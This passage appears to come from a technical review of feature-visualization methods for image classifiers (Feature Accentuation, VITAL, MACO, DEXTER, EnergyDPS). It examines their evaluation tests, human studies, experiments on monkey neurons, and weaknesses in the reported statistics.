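Hamblin and colleagues also ran a version of the path test. They took 1,751 photographs that Inception-V1 classified correctly, from 50 random ImageNet classes. They accentuated each photograph towards its own class at five values of λ (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10).

For each layer, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the activations of an accentuation and those of other photographs in its class. They left out the correlation with its own seed image, which would have been high because the accentuation was made from it. They then compared the average with the correlation among the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used Spearman correlation but got the same result with Pearson, so the change of measure probably matters little.

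Ordinary feature visualizations again did badly. On average, the accentuations correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another, and the paper calls them "super-natural" images. A moderate λ worked best. A large λ gave excellent scores in early layers but lower ones in later layers, and without a penalty the images behaved more like ordinary visualizations.

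A simple model shows how a synthetic image can be more typical of a class than real photographs are. Suppose a photograph's activations are the sum of a part shared by its class and an unrelated part specific to that photograph, and that the two parts have equal variance. The correlation between two photographs of the same class is then 1/2. An image with only the shared part would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them. An accentuation that strengthens the shared part moves a photograph closer to such an image.

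The result is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. An unchanged photograph would also pass the test, and accentuation with a large enough λ leaves the photograph unchanged. The loss also directly rewards keeping early activations close to those of a real photograph. Leaving out the seed image does not remove this advantage, because the accentuation keeps whatever the seed shared with the rest of its class.

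Accentuations scored higher than photographs because of the optimization, not because of copying. The higher scores show that the images became more typical of their class, but not that they explain the particular photograph. Hamblin and colleagues note that accentuations reach high scores partly by using pathways "that exist in other images", which is a disadvantage as well as a strength for a method meant to explain one image.

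The test was also easy because each photograph already belonged to the class towards which the researchers pushed it. The harder cases are misclassified photographs, units inside the network, and pairs such as the iguana and the school bus. A low score for the iguana would have been evidence that the test can detect an invented feature.

### The human experiment

The paper's experiment with people used 50 randomly chosen units from mixed4e, a layer inside Inception-V1. It tested whether an accentuation helps people when a unit responds strongly to an image for reasons that its best natural exemplar does not reveal.

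For each unit, the natural exemplar was the image crop that activated it most. The target, the image to be explained, was chosen from the crops with the 1,000 strongest activations out of about 2.45 million. It was the crop whose activations in the unit's layer were least similar to the exemplar's. The accentuation was made from this target.

Participants had to choose which of two new crops activated the unit more strongly. Both resembled the target about equally in the network's activations, but one activated the unit strongly and the other not at all. Separate groups of 97 or 98 people, recruited online, saw the accentuation, the natural exemplar or no explanation. (The paper gives a total of 298 participants, but its three groups add up to 293.)

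| Explanation | Correct answers | Printed standard error | Units on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Natural exemplar | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuation | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

The paper reports that accentuations helped significantly more than exemplars (p = .021). That result would be impossible with standard errors of about 5 points, because the 2.5-point difference between the two would have a standard error of about 7, giving a p-value of roughly 0.7.

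The mistake may be in the printed standard errors. The standard error of a percentage based on n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4.98 points for p = 0.584 and n = 98. This matches the printed figure exactly, so the calculation seems to count one answer per person. If each participant answered all 50 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point and the p-value about 0.01, much closer to the published one.

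Even if the difference is real, it is small. Accentuations produced two or three more correct answers per hundred than a single natural exemplar, and people were still wrong in more than 40% of trials. For 17 of the 50 units, the group with no explanation did best or tied for best.

The design also favoured accentuations, because the researchers deliberately chose targets unlike the exemplar, while the accentuation was made from the target itself. This is a fair test of the claim that a general example can fail to explain an unusual case. It does not show that accentuations are better than natural exemplars overall, and anyone using exemplars in practice would look at several.

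The experiment had no group that saw ordinary feature visualizations, so its results don't show how much starting from a photograph helped. Hamblin and colleagues left that group out because earlier studies had found exemplars more helpful than such visualizations.

### Randomized and manipulated networks

An explanation of a network should change if someone replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. Some attribution methods fail this check because their maps mostly trace the outlines in the photograph. Hamblin and colleagues tested Feature Accentuation by accentuating a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards four bird classes. As they randomized more layers, the image stopped moving towards the intended birds, and eventually it hardly changed. The method passed the check, but they tested it on only one photograph.

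Geirhos and colleagues found that starting from a photograph did not protect ordinary feature visualization from deliberate manipulation. In their manipulated ResNet-50, the images for every unit in a layer still came out nearly identical. They did not test Accentuation's hidden-layer penalty. The manipulation added components to the network that stay inactive for photographs and take effect when a unit's activation rises far above its natural range. A strong penalty might keep activations below that level, but Accentuation is designed to raise them, so this needs to be tested.

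### Tests on real neurons

Neuroscientists have since used Feature Accentuation to study the visual system, in work involving several of the paper's original authors. They start with an encoding model, which predicts the response of a neuron or brain region as a weighted sum of a network's activations. Researchers can treat that sum as a unit and accentuate a photograph to raise or lower the predicted response. They can then show the new image to the animal or person and measure the actual response.

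Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) applied the method to models of human brain scans in *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*. When they accentuated a photograph of several people in a room for a brain region that responds to faces, the faces became exaggerated and the background changed little. For a region that responds to scenes, the people disappeared and the walls became more prominent. The accentuated images also changed the predicted responses for a second person, but the researchers had not yet shown them to anyone in a scanner.

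Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) supplied that missing step in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They recorded from face-responsive brain areas in two macaques and compared encoding models based on an ordinary ResNet-50 with models based on a version trained to resist adversarial examples. Both kinds of model predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well.

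For each of the five most reliable recording sites, the researchers took ten photographs and made a series of 11 accentuations from each, with predicted responses from low to high. They showed the images to the monkey the next day and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured responses:

| | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
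| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The accentuations also looked different. Those from the adversarially trained network emphasized the contours of faces, while those from the ordinary network emphasized textures such as hair and fur. The method therefore revealed a real difference between two networks that seemed equivalent on photographs. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a similar pattern from five macaques and ten networks, including vision transformers.

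These experiments mainly test whether a network is a good model of the brain. An accentuation that fails to affect a neuron may still accurately show what the network uses. For example, if an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on fur texture, a good explanation should show fur texture.

Experiments on controlling neurons reveal a problem that also matters for explaining networks. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report that the models that failed to control neurons tended to add fine, high-frequency detail to images. They attribute this to features that vary so little among natural images that an encoding model can give them badly wrong weights without losing accuracy.

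Suppose a neuron responds only to feature A, with a weight of 1, and a model of that neuron gives A the correct weight but wrongly gives feature B a weight of 3. Among photographs, A has a standard deviation of 10 and B has one of only 0.1, so the model's predictions are still almost perfect. But an optimizer that follows the model's weights will add three units of B for every unit of A, which raises the predicted response by 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 and the real response by only 1.

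Accentuation's penalty limits how far an image moves from its seed, but it does not distinguish between directions in which photographs normally vary and directions in which they hardly vary. Wang and colleagues call for a version that keeps its changes within the range of natural images.

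## VITAL: matching the activations of real images

MACO and Feature Accentuation limit how an image can change, but both still try to raise the unit's activation. Ada Görgün, Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer gave up that goal in *VITAL* (2025). Their method changes an image until its activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real images. Geirhos and colleagues had suggested abandoning activation maximization as one way forward.

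The new goal discourages repetition, a common fault in feature visualizations. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' eyes. In a photograph of a dog, it has high values at two positions and low values elsewhere. Activation maximization rewards an image covered in eyes, because every extra eye raises the channel's average. VITAL compares the full set of values with those from real photographs, so it penalizes an image covered in eyes for having far too many high values.

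### The sort-matching loss

Take a channel with only three positions. The generated image has the values (5, 1, 3) and a reference image has (2, 9, 4). VITAL pairs the highest value with the highest, the middle with the middle and the lowest with the lowest, so 5 should become 9, 3 should become 4 and 1 should become 2. In the original order, the targets are (9, 2, 4). The loss is the mean squared error:

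[(5 − 9)² + (1 − 2)² + (3 − 4)²] / 3 = (16 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 6

With several reference images, VITAL sorts each image's values and averages the sorted lists rank by rank. If a second reference has the values (6, 1, 8), the sorted lists are (2, 4, 9) and (1, 6, 8). Their average is (1.5, 5, 8.5), so the targets become (8.5, 1.5, 5).

The full procedure is:

1. Choose 50 reference images and run them through the network.
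2. For every channel in four or five layers, sort the values and average them over the references.
3. Start from a random image and shift it slightly at each step.
4. Calculate the loss for each channel and combine the results across layers. If needed, add small penalties for large pixel values and for differences between neighbouring pixels.
5. Change the image to reduce the total, and repeat from step 3.

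VITAL takes about 40 seconds to visualize an output score and two to three minutes to visualize an inner unit. MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds for an output score.

Early layers mainly supply colour and texture, while later ones add shape. But the loss ignores where in the picture each value occurs, so it controls the arrangement of parts only loosely. Görgün and colleagues blame this kind of matching for the unrealistic structure of some images, such as one of a Persian cat. People also found complex objects such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners hard to recognize.

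### Reference images and relevance scores

For an output score, the references are random training photographs of the class. For an inner unit, VITAL cuts the training photographs into patches and keeps the 50 that activate the unit most, with no more than one per photograph. The result is therefore a kind of composite of these natural exemplars.

A composite can include things that merely appear alongside what the unit detects, such as grass in the exemplars of a unit that responds to animals' ears. For inner units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that works backwards from the chosen unit, dividing its activation among the earlier units that contributed to it.

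Suppose a grass channel has an activation of 6 and a relevance of 0, while an ear channel has an activation of 5 and a relevance of 0.8. Multiplying activation by relevance gives 0 for grass and 4 for ears. The generated image must then contain ears to match the references, but adding grass does not improve the match.

The standard version for output scores leaves out relevance. When Görgün and colleagues added it for the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, the image mainly showed the cap and spore colour. Without relevance, it showed the whole mushroom, including the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between an image people can understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning.

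When relevance is left out, VITAL's loss never uses the output score it is supposed to explain, because the class label determines the references and all the matching happens in earlier layers. Replacing the weights that produce the score would not change the generated image. The image shows what the network's layers respond to in photographs of a class, which may include much that the score ignores.

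### The comparison with MACO

Görgün and colleagues generated images of ImageNet classes for five networks. They checked how often each network assigned its images to the intended class, then repeated the check with CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy on photographs that the visualized network had classified correctly.

| Network | Judge | Standard Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
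|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Itself | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% | – |
| | CLIP | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | Itself | 60.1% | 66.1% | 99.97% | – |
| | CLIP | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | Itself | 15.5% | 9.2% | 99.9% | – |
| | CLIP | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | Itself | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% | – |
| | CLIP | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | Itself | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% | – |
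| | CLIP | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

The near-perfect scores from the networks themselves are less impressive than they look. ResNet50 averages each channel of its last block over all positions and computes class scores as weighted sums of those averages. If an image's sorted values in that block exactly match those of its references, its channel averages match too. Its class scores then equal the average scores of the reference photographs, so the network will almost certainly choose the right class.

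The same argument applies to FID, which Görgün and colleagues calculated from ResNet50's second-to-last layer. For that network, VITAL scored 59, MACO 361 and the standard method 422 (lower is better). They acknowledge that this measure is aligned with VITAL's objective.

CLIP provides better evidence because VITAL does not optimize for it. Results from DeepInversion, an older method that matches the mean and variance of activations while also raising the class score, show why testing with a separate model matters. On ResNet50, DeepInversion reached 100% accuracy when ResNet50 classified the images and a better FID than VITAL (36), but CLIP classified only 29.9% of them correctly.

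The retest also helps isolate the effect of MACO's fixed magnitudes. Görgün and colleagues gave MACO and the standard method the same noise and crops, whereas Fel and colleagues had used different transformations for each in their own ablation. CLIP recognized more of MACO's images than of the standard method's on all five networks, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. On DenseNet121, MACO was worse than the standard method on both the network's own accuracy and FID.

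MACO also did worse on inner units. For 90 units of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen one of these photographs. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the standard method and 0.26 for MACO. This is surprising because MACO and the standard method are designed to maximize activation and VITAL is not. In the first human study, the standard method's images had also produced far higher activations than natural exemplars.

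### Why MACO's scores differ so much

In the retest, ResNet50 recognized only 29.4% of the MACO images made to maximize its class scores. This is hard to reconcile with MACO's own benchmark, in which six other classifiers recognized 82 to 97% of MACO's visualizations of ResNetV2.

The two experiments used different networks and software. Fel and colleagues generated images of 512 by 512 pixels and judged them with conventional classifiers instead of CLIP, while the retest used images of 224 by 224 pixels. When Görgün and colleagues raised the resolution to 1,024, ResNet50's accuracy on MACO's images fell to 2.1% and CLIP's to 1.6%, although they themselves found the larger images easier to read.

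MACO's random crops may also contribute to the low scores, since an image that scores well in crops may score lower when the network is given the whole image. Neither paper changed these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. The low scores come from particular settings and may not apply to MACO in general.

### The human studies

The main user study had 58 volunteers and three parts:

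- Participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each visualization matched it.
- They saw patches that strongly activated an inner unit and rated how well visualizations from VITAL and MACO matched them.
- They described a visualization in their own words, without being told the class. A text model then measured how close their description was to the class name.

VITAL did best in all three parts. In the third, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than those of MACO and DeepInversion, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

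The design of the second part favours VITAL, because participants judged how closely an image resembled the unit's strongest exemplars, which is the kind of material VITAL copies. The third part is more convincing, since participants could not answer by matching a picture to a label or a photograph. But it tests whether people recognize the class, not whether they understand what the network uses to detect it.

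The paper's supplement describes a second study, with 42 participants, which followed the patch task of Zimmermann and colleagues and of the MACO paper. It included four output scores and nine inner units of ResNet50:

| Method | Correct, output scores | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Standard Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

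The percentages and study design imply 42 answers per method for the output scores and 126 for the inner units. VITAL therefore leads MACO by only 3 answers on the output scores and 8 on the inner units. If all the answers were independent, Fisher's exact test would give p-values of about 0.24 and 0.10, so chance could explain either difference.

The study reports no results for natural exemplars or for a control group without visualizations. The missing control matters because the task may have been easy. Even with the standard method, participants scored about 90%, against 67% in the earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, and people in the MACO pilot scored 83% with no visualizations. The missing exemplars matter even more for VITAL, which needs real images to make its visualizations. For an inner unit, a researcher could look at the 50 patches directly, and nobody has shown that the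 composite is more useful.

### What the image owes to its references

Görgün and colleagues tested how much the references matter by adding photographs from other classes to the reference set. With 20 of these added, CLIP's accuracy on ResNet50's visualizations fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50's own accuracy stayed at 99.9%. The network and its output scores did not change, so the references caused the entire change in the visualizations.

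Matching the activations of real images can mislead. Geirhos and colleagues imagined a unit that detects grass, in a network whose training images show every cow on grass. If the images that activate the unit most strongly include cows, matching their activations produces a realistic cow in a field. This image would pass the path test but hide the fact that the unit detects grass.

Relevance scores could solve this case. If the cow channels contribute nothing to the unit, LRP should give them a relevance of 0, leaving only the grass for VITAL to draw. This works only if the attribution is accurate and the network represents cows and grass separately. If one earlier channel responds to both, a single relevance score cannot remove the cow and keep the grass. The standard version for output scores lacks this protection, so a "cow" score that depended entirely on grass would still produce a picture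 of a cow.

A fair test would use a network with a known shortcut, such as a classifier trained to recognize cows by the grass, and check whether VITAL reveals the shortcut. The paper's examples show irrelevant details disappearing but do not include such a test.

Görgün and colleagues do not report an experiment on a manipulated network or the path test, which Geirhos and colleagues had recommended for every new method. VITAL would probably score well on the path test, at least in the layers it matches, because its loss rewards natural activations there. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that its visualizations are reliable.

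How well VITAL resists manipulation is harder to predict. It aims for natural activations, so it would probably not trigger the normally inactive components that Geirhos and colleagues added to their manipulated ResNet-50. They note that a method which avoids extreme activations might escape this trick, but they expect adapted versions of the trick to follow. VITAL also gives attackers a new target, because anyone who can change which photographs most activate an inner unit can change the references that VITAL copies.

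### Learned image priors

A learned image prior is another way to make visualizations realistic. A generator G turns a list of numbers c into an image G(c), and researchers adjust c to raise the unit's activation, a(G(c)). But the generator also adds whatever usually appears in such an image. If a unit responds to black and white stripes, the generator may draw a whole zebra on a savannah, and a viewer cannot tell that the legs and the grass came from the generator rather than the network being studied.

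VITAL's reference images can also add unwanted details, but a viewer can inspect all 50 of them, which isn't possible with the huge training set of a modern generator.

Recent methods use diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a text prompt that makes such a model generate images that strongly activate the chosen unit. A language model then describes what the images have in common. In an online study, 100 participants saw more similarities in meaning and context between DEXTER's images and the regions the classifier used than for DiffExplainer, an earlier diffusion method. DiffExplainer did better on shape, texture and colour.

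One of their ablations helps to separate the generator's contribution from the network's. For 30 classes, they generated 100 images with an optimized prompt and 100 with just the class name, then counted how many activated the intended class. The plain name contains no information about how the classifier works:

| Type of class | Class name only | DEXTER's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the object itself | 86.4 | 87.9 |
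| Classifier relies on incidental features | 43.1 | 63.0 |

For the first type, the generator's own representation of the class was enough, and the search added almost nothing. The gain of about 20 images for the second type suggests that DEXTER found something specific to the classifier. A high activation alone is therefore poor evidence that a generated image explains a network.

Text prompts also work poorly for units that have no simple description. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4 on a feature inside the vision model DINOv3, compared with about 15 for other methods.

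That paper's own method, EnergyDPS, provides the strongest evidence so far for diffusion-based visualization. It uses no prompt. At every step of the noise removal, it also pushes the image in the direction that raises the unit's activation s(x). The aim is to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of an image under the generator and β sets the strength of the push. Suppose the generator produces only two kinds of image. Ninety per cent are landscapes with an activation of 0, and ten per cent are birds with an activation of 3. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 for landscapes and 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.0 for birds, so about 69% of the images will show birds. With β = 2, the figure is 98%. An artificial pattern with a probability of 0 never appears, however strongly it activates the unit. This keeps out noise, but it can also hide something unnatural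 that the unit really responds to, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

They tested EnergyDPS on 100 random features of DINOv3 against MACO and DiffExplainer, with all three methods tuned to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models saw sets of four images without knowing which method had made them, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set showed a shared concept. All six gave EnergyDPS the highest average. The four people's scores average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer (the paper's summary table gives slightly different figures). The four people disagreed widely about the size of the gap. One gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

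Raters found the images clear, but they did not have to predict what would activate a feature, so a clear but wrong picture could still score well. The study also left out VITAL and did not ask raters to judge natural exemplars.

The researchers ran two further experiments on the generator's influence. When they replaced their generator with one trained only on faces, an automatic image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, although the network and the features had not changed. In the other experiment, stronger guidance moved the images of one feature steadily further from what the generator produced by itself, so the feature did shape the result. Neither experiment shows which details of a particular image came from the network.

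EnergyDPS can also show how a feature's images change with its activation. For one feature, images with low activations showed green surfaces and white lines like a tennis court's. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and became the most consistent element, while the surroundings varied more. An image made only to maximize the activation could have shown the ball without the court.
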